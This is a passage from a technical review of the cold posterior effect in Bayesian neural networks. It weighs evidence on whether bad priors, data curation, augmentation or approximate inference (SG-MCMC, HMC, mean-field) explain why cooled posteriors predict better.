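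To keep the comparison fair, the team gave every subset the same number of gradient updates, doubling the number of passes through the data whenever the subset halved. They cooled the whole posterior, so the temperature did not change the balance between likelihood and prior. They measured the strength of the effect with a ratio:

CPE ratio = (test cross-entropy at the best temperature) / (test cross-entropy at T = 1)

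A ratio of 1 means no temperature beat T = 1, and a ratio of 0.8 means cooling cut the loss by a fifth. The team picked the best of six temperatures on the test set, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, and chance differences between runs can only lower it.

The effect appeared on the subsets and grew as the subsets got smaller. The paper calls this "a strong indication that the prior is at fault". The result is at least hard to reconcile with curation as the only cause.

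When the team repeated the experiment on other datasets, small subsets of handwritten digits and of IMDB reviews also showed the effect, but CIFAR-10 showed almost none, even at small sizes. This is a problem for the bad prior hypothesis, because networks drawn from the N(0, I) prior had looked so implausible for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A prior can suit one task and not another, so the SVHN result could still be due to the prior. But the one-class test evidently does not predict where the effect will occur.

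### Subsets with curation or augmentation added

To separate the effects of curation and dataset size, the team compared random, curated and augmented subsets of SVHN at three sizes (4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 images). For the curated subsets, they chose the number of simulated labellers so that about 17,000 to 18,000 images remained, then randomly sampled the required number. They kept the original labels rather than the consensus ones so that each image had the same label in every version.

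The cold posterior effect (CPE) ratio fell as the dataset grew, and augmented subsets showed a strong effect. The team concluded that augmentation, curation and the prior can each produce a CPE alone and that no single fix is likely, but they did not claim that the three are independent. If shifting a picture of a house number slightly doesn't change its meaning, a good prior would already favour functions that ignore such shifts. The need for augmentation could then be a symptom of a bad prior.

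### What else changes when the data shrink

With fewer training examples, the prior has more influence, but there is also more uncertainty about the weights, so the temperature matters more whatever the reason for cooling. A stronger cold posterior effect on small datasets therefore doesn't by itself show that the prior is bad.

A completely flat prior has no influence on the estimate of a Gaussian's mean, however many observations there are. With this prior, setting T = 0, which removes all the spread in the posterior, worsens the average score by about 0.003 nats per prediction with nine observations and by 0.00003 with 90. The loss from a wrong temperature thus falls about a hundredfold when the data grow tenfold.

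McLatchie and colleagues proved a general version of this for models whose posterior concentrates, but their proof does not cover neural networks. If something similar holds for neural networks, a mistake in the likelihood would also move the CPE ratio away from 1 as the dataset shrinks. The same reasoning might apply to the reinforcement learning agents of van der Vaart and colleagues, which start with almost no data and did better with cooled posteriors.

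The sampler also changes with n. In Wenzel and colleagues' code, which both teams used, the size of a simulation step is proportional to 1/√n. With the same number of updates, the sampler therefore follows a path 2.8 times as long on 4,096 images as on 32,768. A weakness of the Bayes posterior might appear only on longer paths. But the SVHN team repeated the experiment with fewer updates for smaller subsets, down to 512 images, and got almost identical results. Path length is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these results do not show that the sampler was accurate at any size.

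### One dataset is not an average

The theorem in favour of T = 1 concerns an average over problems drawn from the prior, but the SVHN subsets all come from one problem. With n observations instead of nine, the best temperature in the earlier Gaussian example, for a fixed true mean μ, is (n + μ²)/(n + 1):

| Observations | True mean 0 | True mean 1 | True mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
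| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.03 |

In the column for a true mean of 0, cooling helps more as the dataset gets smaller, even though the prior, the likelihood and the inference are correct. This happens because the true mean lies closer to the centre of the prior than a typical draw from it. Repeating the SVHN runs with three random seeds does not rule out this effect, because the seeds change the subsets and the sampling noise but not the underlying problem.

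Experiments with simple models also give varied results on single datasets. McLatchie and colleagues chose the temperature by leave-one-out cross-validation in a correct Gaussian model. On small datasets, this usually selected an extreme temperature that either ignored the data or removed all the posterior's spread. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* describes a regression with 100 observations, 20 coefficients and the correct model. Averaged over many simulated datasets, an overconfident approximation predicted better than the exact posterior. The theorem allows this if the true coefficients differ from typical draws from the prior. The post suggests that the overconfidence acted as an extra prior, and recommends choosing a better prior over tuning a temperature.

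Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, make the general point that Bayesian inference does not readily provide high-probability guarantees about performance on new data. Without using data augmentation, they approximated the posteriors of image classifiers with a Gaussian around a trained network and tuned the prior variance on the training data. Depending on the dataset, a cold, an ordinary or a warm posterior gave the best log-likelihood.

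However, chance is a less plausible explanation when a model has many independent parameters. If the Gaussian model has thousands of independent means instead of one, μ² in the formula becomes the average of their squares. For nearly every draw from the prior, that average is close to 1, and so is the best temperature. A best temperature far below 1 would then mean that the truth is unlike almost anything the prior generates, which is a reasonable definition of a bad prior. The weights of a neural network do not act independently, so the argument is only suggestive there. It does imply that a large, repeatable gain from cooling is less likely than a small one to be an accident of one dataset.

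### Two clusters and a straight line

The clearest evidence that the prior is the cause comes from a toy problem in the 2021 paper. The team drew points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with variance 1 in each direction. The best boundary between them is the line y = −x. The team then sampled the posterior of a network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, computing each gradient on the full dataset.

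The cold posterior effect grew stronger as the number of points fell. With 32 points, the decision boundary at T = 1 was more complicated than the one at T = 0.01.

This setting has no data augmentation, curated labels, batch normalisation or small-batch noise. The likelihood is also correct, because the true log-odds are 2(x + y), which a ReLU network can represent exactly. The paper's statement that some setting of the weights achieves perfect classification is loose, since the clusters overlap and even the best line misclassifies about 8% of points. This leaves the prior as the main candidate, along with any remaining error in the sampler.

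The team hypothesises that the Gaussian prior over weights favours overcomplicated functions and that cooling counteracts this. This would explain why neural networks need a temperature below 1 when statisticians usually recommend one above 1. In the statisticians' examples, the prior centres on a simple solution that predicts well, so giving the prior more weight helps. For neural networks, giving it more weight may make predictions worse.

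Cooling could counteract the prior while also sharpening it, probably because nearly all draws from a Gaussian prior over many weights lie far from its peak, where all the weights are zero and the network's output is constant. Cooling to T = 0.01 shrinks the prior's standard deviation tenfold. Under the prior alone, the hidden units then contribute about a hundredth as much to the output, because their contribution is a product of weights from two layers. Cooling thus shifts the prior towards simpler functions, but the data also count a hundred times as much, so they can still move the weights away from zero.

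If the benefit comes from simpler functions, a tighter Gaussian prior might have worked as well at T = 1. The toy experiment kept the prior variance at 1, so it cannot separate the benefit of simpler functions from the benefit of counting the data more heavily.

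## Do better priors remove the effect?

Rescaling the Gaussian prior never removed the cold posterior effect in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, but a prior with a different shape might. Fortuin and colleagues looked for such a prior by studying the weights of networks that already predicted well. Their team included Florian Wenzel, who had suspected the prior in his 2020 paper, and Laurence Aitchison, who mainly blamed the likelihood.

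### Reading a prior off trained networks

They trained networks using SGD without a weight penalty, so that no prior could influence the result, and then measured the distribution of the weights. If trained weights look very different from draws from the usual Gaussian prior, that prior gives too little probability to networks that work.

The procedure is a rough version of expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and refitting the prior to them. SGD does the inference and a person picks the new prior. Choosing a prior from the training data risks overfitting, so Fortuin and colleagues took only the prior's general shape from the measurements. SGD is also an imperfect substitute for inference, because a weight that the data barely constrain may stay close to its random starting value. The measurements therefore partly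 reflect how SGD behaves.

In a fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, large weights were much more common than they would be under a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially with the size of the weight, fitted fairly well. In a layer of 10,000 weights, the expected number more than four standard deviations from zero is less than one under a Gaussian, about 35 under a Laplace and about 62 under a Student-t with three degrees of freedom.

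In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the weight distributions had somewhat heavy tails in the early layers and were close to Gaussian in the later ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that units in early layers respond to a small patch of the image, so they need a few large weights inside the patch and near-zero weights elsewhere.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Neighbouring weights in a 3-by-3 filter also tended to have similar values, more strongly in the later layers of the ResNet-20. The team found no such pattern between channels (the different filters of one layer), but this method could hardly have found one, because reordering the channels leaves the network's function unchanged.

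From these measurements they chose three alternatives to the independent Gaussian: a Laplace prior, a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, and a Gaussian prior with correlated weights. In the correlated prior, the covariance of two weights in the same filter at distance d is

σ² exp(−d/λ), with σ = λ = 1

The correlation is therefore 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.06 between weights at opposite corners of the filter. Weights in different filters remain independent.

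They sampled the posteriors with SG-MCMC, running five chains for each combination of network, dataset, prior and temperature. They ran each chain for 2,700 passes through the data and saved 250 networks from it. The main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

### Fully connected networks

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error and cross-entropy than the Gaussian prior at every temperature, except for the Student-t on digits at low temperatures. The Gaussian prior produced a cold posterior effect, which disappeared or reversed with the heavy-tailed priors. Temperatures above 1 didn't help the heavy-tailed priors either, so their best temperature was close to 1, as theory predicts for a correct model.

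These results imply that the Laplace posterior at T = 1 did about as well as, or better than, the Gaussian posterior at any temperature. The ranking of the priors also held for networks with two to four layers, for two other activation functions, and for prior variances four times larger or smaller. The chains agreed closely. The R-hat statistic, which compares variation between chains with variation within them, was at most 1.007 for the loss. A value of 1 means full agreement, and statisticians recommend a value below 1.01.

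The heavy-tailed priors did not improve everything. They gave worse calibration on rotated images of the digits. On the clothing pictures, they gave better calibration but made the networks worse at recognising unfamiliar images.

The advantage also disappeared in regression, where T = 1 was best under every prior on nine small tabular datasets. The Student-t had the lowest median error on four of them, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. The R-hat values in these experiments ranged from 1.5 to 2.5, so the chains had not explored the posterior properly and the comparison is weak evidence about the exact posteriors.

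Theorists have since studied why heavy tails might suit neural networks. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) shows that heavier-tailed priors on the weights produce even heavier-tailed priors on functions. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) observes that a unit's output becomes heavier-tailed with depth even under Gaussian weights. It also proves that posteriors with heavy-tailed priors approach the truth at the best possible rate for any exponent below 1. Such exponents give warm posteriors, so the theorem does not explain an advantage from cooling.

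Both papers cite Fortuin and colleagues as finding that heavy-tailed priors weaken the cold posterior effect. That is accurate, but in convolutional networks the effect weakened for a less encouraging reason.

### Convolutional networks

| Network and data | Prior | At T = 1, compared with the Gaussian | At low T, compared with the Gaussian | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected; digits and clothing | Heavy-tailed | better | mostly better | gone or reversed |
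| Small convolutional; digits and clothing | Heavy-tailed | similar | worse | gone |
| Small convolutional; digits and clothing | Correlated | similar | slightly better | about the same |
| ResNet-20; CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Correlated | slightly better | clearly better | larger |

In the small convolutional networks, all the priors performed similarly at T = 1. Cooling improved predictions under the Gaussian priors and worsened them under the heavy-tailed ones. The heavy-tailed priors removed the effect only because cooling no longer helped, and the best predictions came from Gaussian priors with cooled posteriors.

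In the ResNet-20, however, the correlated prior enlarged the effect. It improved predictions a little at T = 1, which makes it a better prior by the usual measure, but it improved them much more at low temperatures. Nabarro and colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with this study, cite this result against the idea that a better prior will remove the effect.

The team trained the ResNet-20 with data augmentation, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems against the prior as the cause of the effect. If the sampler undercounts augmented copies, a better prior over filters would not correct this. A different kind of prior might, such as one that favours functions insensitive to small shifts.

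The ResNet-20 chains also agreed less well, with R-hat values for the loss of up to 1.07 with augmentation and 1.13 without. Fortuin and colleagues argue that the correlated prior must suit image data because its chains mixed best, since a good prior lies close to the posterior and makes sampling easier. Their tables only partly support this, because with augmentation the correlated prior had the highest R-hat for the loss of the four priors, at 1.066 compared with 1.047 for the Student-t.

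### Why better predictions and a smaller effect can come apart

The cold posterior effect is the difference between the score at T = 1 and the score at the best lower temperature. A new prior changes both scores. The effect shrinks if the prior improves the score more at T = 1 than at low temperatures, or if it only worsens the score at low temperatures.

At T = 1, the prior determines how widely the weights spread in directions that the data don't constrain. Near T = 0, the weights barely spread, and the prior acts only as a penalty that helps select the network the sampler settles on. A prior that works well as a penalty may therefore still describe the spread at T = 1 poorly.

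The correlated prior steers training towards smooth filters, which suit natural images, because it penalises adjacent weights less when they are similar. For two adjacent weights considered alone, the independent Gaussian gives a penalty of 1 whether both equal 1 or one is 1 and the other −1. The correlated prior lowers the penalty to 0.73 for equal weights and raises it to 1.58 for opposite ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that ResNets overfit at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior reduces this overfitting, which would explain why it helps most there.

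Cooling the whole posterior also tightens each prior by a different amount. At T = 0.1, the change is as follows:

| Prior | Standard deviation left at T = 0.1 | Shape after cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 32% | Gaussian |
| Correlated Gaussian | 32% | Gaussian with the same correlations |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 16% | Student-t with 39 degrees of freedom, almost Gaussian |
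| Laplace | 10% | Laplace |

The same temperature thus tightens a Laplace prior about three times as much as a Gaussian one, and it removes the heavy tails for which the Student-t was chosen. Part of the harm from cooling under heavy-tailed priors could come from this extra tightening. Tempering only the likelihood would avoid the problem, since the prior would stay the same at every temperature.

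### HMC results: the weight prior hardly matters

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* studies the prior with full-batch HMC at T = 1, without augmentation. One experiment varied the variance of a Gaussian prior for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for the CNN-LSTM on IMDB film reviews. Performance was strong over a wide range of variances. Very small variances hurt it, and very large ones did much less harm. The Bayesian average beat a network trained with SGD at every variance.

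The team then compared three families of priors on IMDB. The Gaussian and the heavier-tailed logistic both had variance 1/40, and the third was a mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160.

| Prior | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.304 | 0.024 |

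The logistic prior did best on all three measures, but only slightly. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points on the usual IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, and each row comes from a single chain of 80 samples. The paper concludes that the architecture affects which functions are likely more than the weight prior does.

One proposed reason for this insensitivity is that a large prior variance makes networks with very confident predictions more likely, and once those predictions are close to 0 or 1, a still larger variance changes little. The average over networks can still be sensible. For example, if half the networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the average is 0.5. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability of the true class swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 as the HMC chain moved. In the ResNet-20, normalisation is probably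 another reason, since it largely cancels the scale of the weights.

These results conflict less with those of Fortuin and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both papers found that the weight prior makes little difference to convolutional networks at T = 1. Fortuin and colleagues found their large gains in fully connected networks, and the HMC study did not compare prior families in those networks. The logistic prior is also a mild alternative, with lighter tails than a Laplace prior of the same variance. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues also found little difference between prior families, though they used cruder approximations to the posterior.

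The HMC study didn't vary the temperature for each prior, so we can't tell from it whether a prior changes the size of the effect. It did test temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the IMDB network under one Gaussian prior, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and cross-entropy. Wenzel and colleagues had found a clear effect with the same architecture, but their prior variance was 1, around 40 times the HMC study's. The two studies also used different samplers, so either the prior or the sampler could explain the different result.

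### Priors defined on functions

If the functions matter more than the weights, one can first choose a prior over functions and then look for a prior over weights that produces it. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process as the target, since its settings directly control how large and smooth the functions are.

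Their algorithm draws functions from the Gaussian process and from the network's current prior, and evaluates both sets on a sample of inputs. It then estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It adjusts the parameters of the weight prior to reduce this distance, and repeats. The procedure uses training inputs but no labels. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of target is a heuristic.

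The matched prior fixes a problem that Wenzel and colleagues had reported with the standard Gaussian prior. Random networks drawn from the Gaussian prior each put nearly all the handwritten digits in one class, while those drawn from the matched prior spread their predictions over all ten classes.

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues sampled with SG-MCMC, without augmentation, and averaged the results over four runs. They also tried a hierarchical prior, in which the variance of each layer's weights is itself uncertain and the sampler infers it along with the weights. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

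| Prior and temperature | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, T = 1 | 74.65 | 85.34 | 81.47 |
| Standard Gaussian, cooled | 74.08 | 87.70 | 82.25 |
| Matched Gaussian, T = 1 | 75.15 | 86.86 | 83.34 |
| Hierarchical, not matched, T = 1 | 75.22 | 87.26 | 86.03 |
| Hierarchical, matched, T = 1 | 76.51 | 88.20 | 87.03 |

With the matched hierarchical prior, the ordinary Bayes posterior beat the cooled posterior under the standard prior in all three networks, as expected if cooling compensates for a bad prior. But most of the improvement in the two larger networks came from making the variances adjustable. In the PreResNet-20, that step added 1.9 points and the matching added another 0.9. This makes one reader's 2020 objection, that work from the 1990s used adjustable scales, a reasonable one.

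The table also shows that cooling raised the accuracy of the PreResNet-20 by 2.4 points without augmentation, whereas other teams found almost no gain in similar networks. Tran and colleagues used a different sampler and a different scale for the weights, and either could explain the discrepancy. Cooling lowered the accuracy of LeNet-5, the smallest network. They call that loss dramatic, but it is only 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each accuracy.

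They conjecture that cooling helps only networks with far more weights than the data require. Their regression experiments are consistent with this. In predicting the strength of concrete, cooling under the standard prior barely changed the negative log-likelihood of a network with one hidden layer (3.106 against 3.104) but improved that of an eight-layer network from 3.184 to 3.092. With the matched hierarchical prior, the eight-layer network reached 3.109 without cooling. The matched priors also beat the standard Gaussian by a wide margin on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where a bad prior should do the most harm.

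Tran and colleagues cooled the posterior only under the standard Gaussian prior. Cooling might improve predictions under the matched prior too, in which case the effect would remain.

### Changing the prior and the likelihood in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning experiments where colder posteriors did better, van der Vaart and colleagues changed both the prior and the likelihood. Their agent learns Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. It trains on the temporal difference error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. The usual likelihood assumes that these errors are Gaussian.

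Van der Vaart and colleagues first measured the weights of ordinary Q-learning agents trained on 18 simple environments. As in supervised learning, the weight distributions had heavier tails than a Gaussian, close to those of a Laplace. They then replaced the Gaussian prior with a Laplace of the same standard deviation and kept all other settings as tuned for the Gaussian. Returns at T = 1 improved significantly across 30 random seeds.

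They then learned a prior from data by fitting a flexible 11-parameter distribution to each layer's weights from networks trained on environments other than the four test games. This prior improved returns again and nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. It had little effect at T = 0, so the gap narrowed because the Bayes posterior improved.

The likelihood was harder to fix. Statistical tests rejected both a Gaussian and a logistic distribution for the temporal difference errors in every environment, and the shape of the error distribution varied widely between environments. The team therefore fitted a separate likelihood for each test game, using the errors of an agent already trained on that game. With the learned prior and this likelihood, the agent at T = 1 outperformed the agent at T = 0 in three games, and neither agent learned anything in the fourth.

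Yet all these agents did significantly worse than those with only the learned prior. The fitted likelihood had a very sharp peak, which probably made the optimisation unstable, especially early in training when errors are large. The paper concludes that a realistic likelihood "closes the cold posterior effect", but it did so by making the T = 0 agents much worse. The result for the learned prior is better evidence because predictions at T = 1 improved in absolute terms.

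### What a fair test of a better prior would be

A new prior should pass two tests. Its posterior at T = 1 should predict at least as well as the old prior's posterior at its best temperature, which rules out priors that remove the effect by making the cold posterior predict worse. Cooling the new posterior should also bring no further gain, which rules out priors that improve predictions but leave the benefit of cooling unexplained.

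The Laplace prior in fully connected networks passes both tests. The matched hierarchical prior passes the first test, but nobody has run the second on it. The correlated prior in the ResNet-20 fails the second test. In Q-learning, the learned prior nearly passes in three of four games.

The source of the prior also matters. Fortuin and colleagues measured weights on the same kinds of images they later used for testing, so the prior could have contained some information about the task. Van der Vaart and colleagues avoided this by learning the prior on other games, which is closer to the idea that a prior represents knowledge from before the data arrive.

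Each prior also needs its own tuning, because comparing a Laplace and a Gaussian at one fixed scale can favor the one that suits that scale. The likelihood, the augmentation and the sampler should stay the same, but the sampler should be checked for every prior, since a prior can make the posterior easier or harder to explore. The test should cover many tasks.

Such a test would take a lot of compute. Tran and colleagues used cross-validation to tune just four prior variances of a network with one hidden layer, trying 6,561 combinations. The search took more than a day on 512 processor cores and found settings only slightly better than those from matching a Gaussian process. Repeating it at every temperature, for several families of priors and a network the size of a ResNet-20, would take far more compute than any of these studies used.

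## How much of the effect comes from approximate inference?

The theorem in favour of T = 1 applies to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a ResNet. If an approximation spreads its predictions too widely, cooling may correct that error, and the prior and likelihood would not need to change. The plausibility of this explanation depends on the approximation method, because each method distorts the posterior differently.

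### How each method can distort the posterior

An SG-MCMC sampler moves in discrete steps and estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. It also skips the accept-or-reject test with which exact samplers correct their errors. Both shortcuts tend to spread the samples too widely, as the simplest such sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), shows on a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior with variance v. At each step, SGLD moves by h/2 times the gradient of the log posterior and adds noise of variance h. With perfect gradients, its samples have variance

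v / (1 − h/4v)

The variance of the samples is always larger than the posterior variance v. With v = 0.1, as in the example with nine observations, and step size h = 0.1, it is 0.133. If small batches add an error of variance 10 to each gradient, it rises to 0.167. Sampling at T = 0.5 then brings it back to exactly 0.1, so a "cold" sampler gives the ordinary Bayes posterior.

In a neural network, a step that is small for weights the data don't constrain can be large for directions the data constrain tightly. The excess spread is then mostly in the directions that affect predictions on the training inputs.

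HMC simulates a particle moving across the posterior for thousands of small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that exactly corrects the simulation error. Its remaining weakness is that a finite chain can miss a region that holds much of the probability, and no diagnostic can rule this out.

Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent, so even with more computation it cannot represent a posterior in which two weights vary widely but their sum hardly varies.

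### Testing the sampler with thermometers

Wenzel and colleagues used two techniques to reduce the errors of SG-MCMC. Preconditioning rescales the sampler's motion layer by layer, because some layers are more sensitive than others. Cyclical time stepping starts each cycle with large steps and shrinks them towards zero. The sampler saves a network only at the end of a cycle, when the simulation is most accurate.

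They then borrowed two diagnostics from molecular simulation. The kinetic temperature of a layer is the average squared momentum of its weights, scaled by the preconditioner. In an accurate simulation, this temperature should equal T up to a known amount of chance variation. For a layer with 1,000 weights at T = 1, 99% of readings should fall between about 0.89 and 1.12. The configurational temperature is the average product of each weight and the gradient of the negative log posterior with respect to that weight. It should also equal T on average.

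At T = 1, the two techniques had the following effects on the share of kinetic temperatures inside the 99% range and on test accuracy:

| Sampler | ResNet-20, in range | ResNet-20, accuracy | CNN-LSTM, in range | CNN-LSTM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | 98.9% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 81.95% |
| Cyclical steps only | 97.7% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 51.3% |
| Preconditioning only | 90.5% | 88.0% | 49% | 74.5% |
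| Neither | 67.6% | 86.9% | 38.4% | 50.0% |

For the image model, the accuracy of the simulation has little effect on the result. Even the crudest sampler loses only 1.3 points, whereas cooling gains about four. The configurational temperature was 0.94, slightly below the target, so the sampler was if anything a little too cold, which would not create a need for more cooling.

The text model's accuracy, by contrast, can fall to 50% without both techniques, which is no better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative. With both, about 5% of the readings still fell outside a range that should exclude only 1%. The model's accuracy at T = 1 depends so strongly on the sampler that a better one might have raised it further.

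Both diagnostics test only whether the sampler moves correctly in the region it is in, so a chain that stays in one small part of the posterior can pass them.

### Other checks on SG-MCMC

Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with HMC on networks with one to three layers of ten units, using 100 synthetic training points from a network drawn from the prior. Both samplers predicted best at T = 1, as they should on such data. Their predictions were nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.00001 for one layer and 0.001 for two or three, so leaving out HMC's accept-or-reject step did little harm. But both samplers used the full dataset at each step, so the comparison does not test the effect of batch noise, and the networks had at most a few hundred weights, compared with 270,000 in a ResNet-20.

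A separate test of batch noise repeated the image experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images. A temperature below 1 was best at every size, and the same held for the text model. The smallest batches gave the lowest cross-entropy, although they add the most noise. Batch noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the effect.

Averaging only 27 networks might also have hurt predictions at T = 1, where the networks differ most. Wenzel and colleagues fitted a curve to the cross-entropy as a function of the number of networks and extrapolated it to infinitely many. By this estimate, the image model's cross-entropy at T = 1 would fall from 0.358 to about 0.341, which is still worse than that of the cold posteriors.

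They also checked whether sampling drives the network away from the good region that SGD finds. After training with SGD, they sampled for 500 epochs and then switched back to SGD, and the network recovered its original accuracy.

They concluded that SG-MCMC is "accurate enough". Their evidence supports this fairly well for the image model with respect to local accuracy. The evidence for the text model is weaker, and a later experiment with a better sampler produced the opposite result.

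### HMC at full scale

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran full-batch HMC on networks of realistic size. Its main results at T = 1 used 512 TPUs and three chains per dataset, without data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, each chain discarded 50 samples and kept 240, and each sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour. The three chains together used as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD.

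The chains gave similar predictions but less similar weights. The R-hat statistic was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space. This matters less than it seems, because very different weights can give the same function.

With this sampler, the Bayes posterior at T = 1 did better than a single SGD network and a deep ensemble of 50 networks, in both accuracy and log-likelihood, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. The team also measured how closely cheaper methods reproduce the HMC predictions for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

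| Method, T = 1 | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Average distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SG-MCMC with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| The same with preconditioning (Wenzel and colleagues' sampler) | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
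| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The distance is the total variation between predicted class probabilities, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. The HMC entries compare one chain with the other two, so they show the best agreement one could expect.

By these measures, Wenzel and colleagues' sampler is no closer to the posterior than a deep ensemble, which is not designed to sample from it. This weakens their claim that the sampler is accurate. But its error does not support blaming it for the cold posterior effect, since its predictions were slightly more confident than HMC's. If excess spread caused the effect, they should have been less confident, as SGLD's were.

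A sampler's settings can matter as much as its design. In its test of augmentation, the same team ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation and with filter response normalisation, and got 84.3% at T = 1. Here, the same algorithm gave 87.5% with tuned settings and some other differences in the network and data. That gap is nearly as large as the gain from cooling.

The team ran no HMC temperature sweep on CIFAR-10, so HMC's lead over SGD does not show that T = 1 is the best temperature for that dataset. The baselines were also trained without data augmentation, whereas a ResNet-20 trained with augmentation and SGD reached 92.22% in Wenzel and colleagues' work. The study therefore shows that an accurate Bayes posterior can predict well, but not how it would perform with augmentation, where the effect is strongest.

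### The conflict over film reviews

The study includes only one HMC temperature sweep on a benchmark, for the CNN-LSTM on IMDB. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at T = 1, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. Wenzel and colleagues had found that the same architecture predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. The sweep used far less computation than the study's main results, with one chain of 40 samples on eight GPUs at each of six temperatures from 10 to 0.03.

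The samplers are one possible reason for the conflict. According to the HMC study, SGLD-type samplers tend to spread too widely, and the text model in Wenzel and colleagues' plots did well at T = 1 when the batches were large. Large batches add less noise, so this fits the idea that part of the gain from cooling came from correcting the samplers' excess spread.

The priors also differed. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1 and cooled the whole posterior. Cooling multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by T, so their best temperatures reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.2. The HMC study's main text gives a prior variance of 1/40 for the sweep, and its appendix gives 1/50, chosen to save computation. This discrepancy hardly matters, because the standard deviations differ by only about 11% and performance in the study was insensitive to much larger changes. Both values lie within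 the range that Wenzel and colleagues reached only by cooling, so the HMC study already had a similarly tight prior at T = 1.

However, the HMC study found that very wide priors do little harm at T = 1, which counts against this explanation. A rerun of Wenzel and colleagues' released code in the same study, with default settings, reached a cross-entropy of 0.35 at T = 1, compared with the original 0.425, which also counts against it. If the defaults matched the published settings, neither the prior nor the sampler alone explains the original result.

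To keep the acceptance rate near 100% in the HMC sweep, the team cut the step size more than thirtyfold between T = 1 and T = 0.03. Wenzel and colleagues also found that HMC worked less well at low temperatures. In their small three-layer network, 2,500 samples were equivalent to only about 189 independent ones at the worst temperature. A chain of 40 samples may therefore underestimate how well the cold posteriors predict. HMC runs with a prior variance of 1 and longer cold chains would settle the question, but neither team reported them.

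The IMDB result was the main evidence for a strong effect without augmentation or curated images. After the HMC sweep and the rerun, it is better treated as unexplained than as proof of a bad prior.

### Cooling under accurate inference

HMC did show a cold posterior effect on corrupted test inputs. The last column of the table above gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at several intensities. HMC was slightly less accurate than a single SGD network and about eight points less accurate than SGLD. The study suggests that good results on such tests may be a sign of poor approximation.

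A possible reason comes from the team's experiment on noisy handwritten digits, where sampling at T = 0.001 closed the gap to SGD. They attribute the gap at T = 1 to the individual networks that HMC draws, which fit the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging the networks makes up for this on clean digits but not on noisy ones. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to the pixels, SGD classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, and a single HMC sample about 20%. Changing the scale of the prior did not close the gap at T = 1.

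Inference error cannot explain this result, because the sampler was the most accurate one available. But the effect is narrower than the one Wenzel and colleagues reported. The theorem in favour of T = 1 assumes that test data come from the same process as the training data, and noisy digits do not. The team that ran the noisy-digit experiment expected cooling to help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images too, but did not test this.

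### Why mean-field inference can be underconfident

Odgers and colleagues (2026) show that in linear regression, mean-field inference gives too little uncertainty about the weights, as statisticians usually warn, but not about predictions on inputs like the training data. They assume a correct prior and likelihood and use no augmentation, so any gain from cooling in their model comes from the approximation alone.

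In this setting, the mean-field posterior has the same mean as the exact posterior. Its variance for each weight is one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the exact posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). That is the variance the weight would have if all other weights were known.

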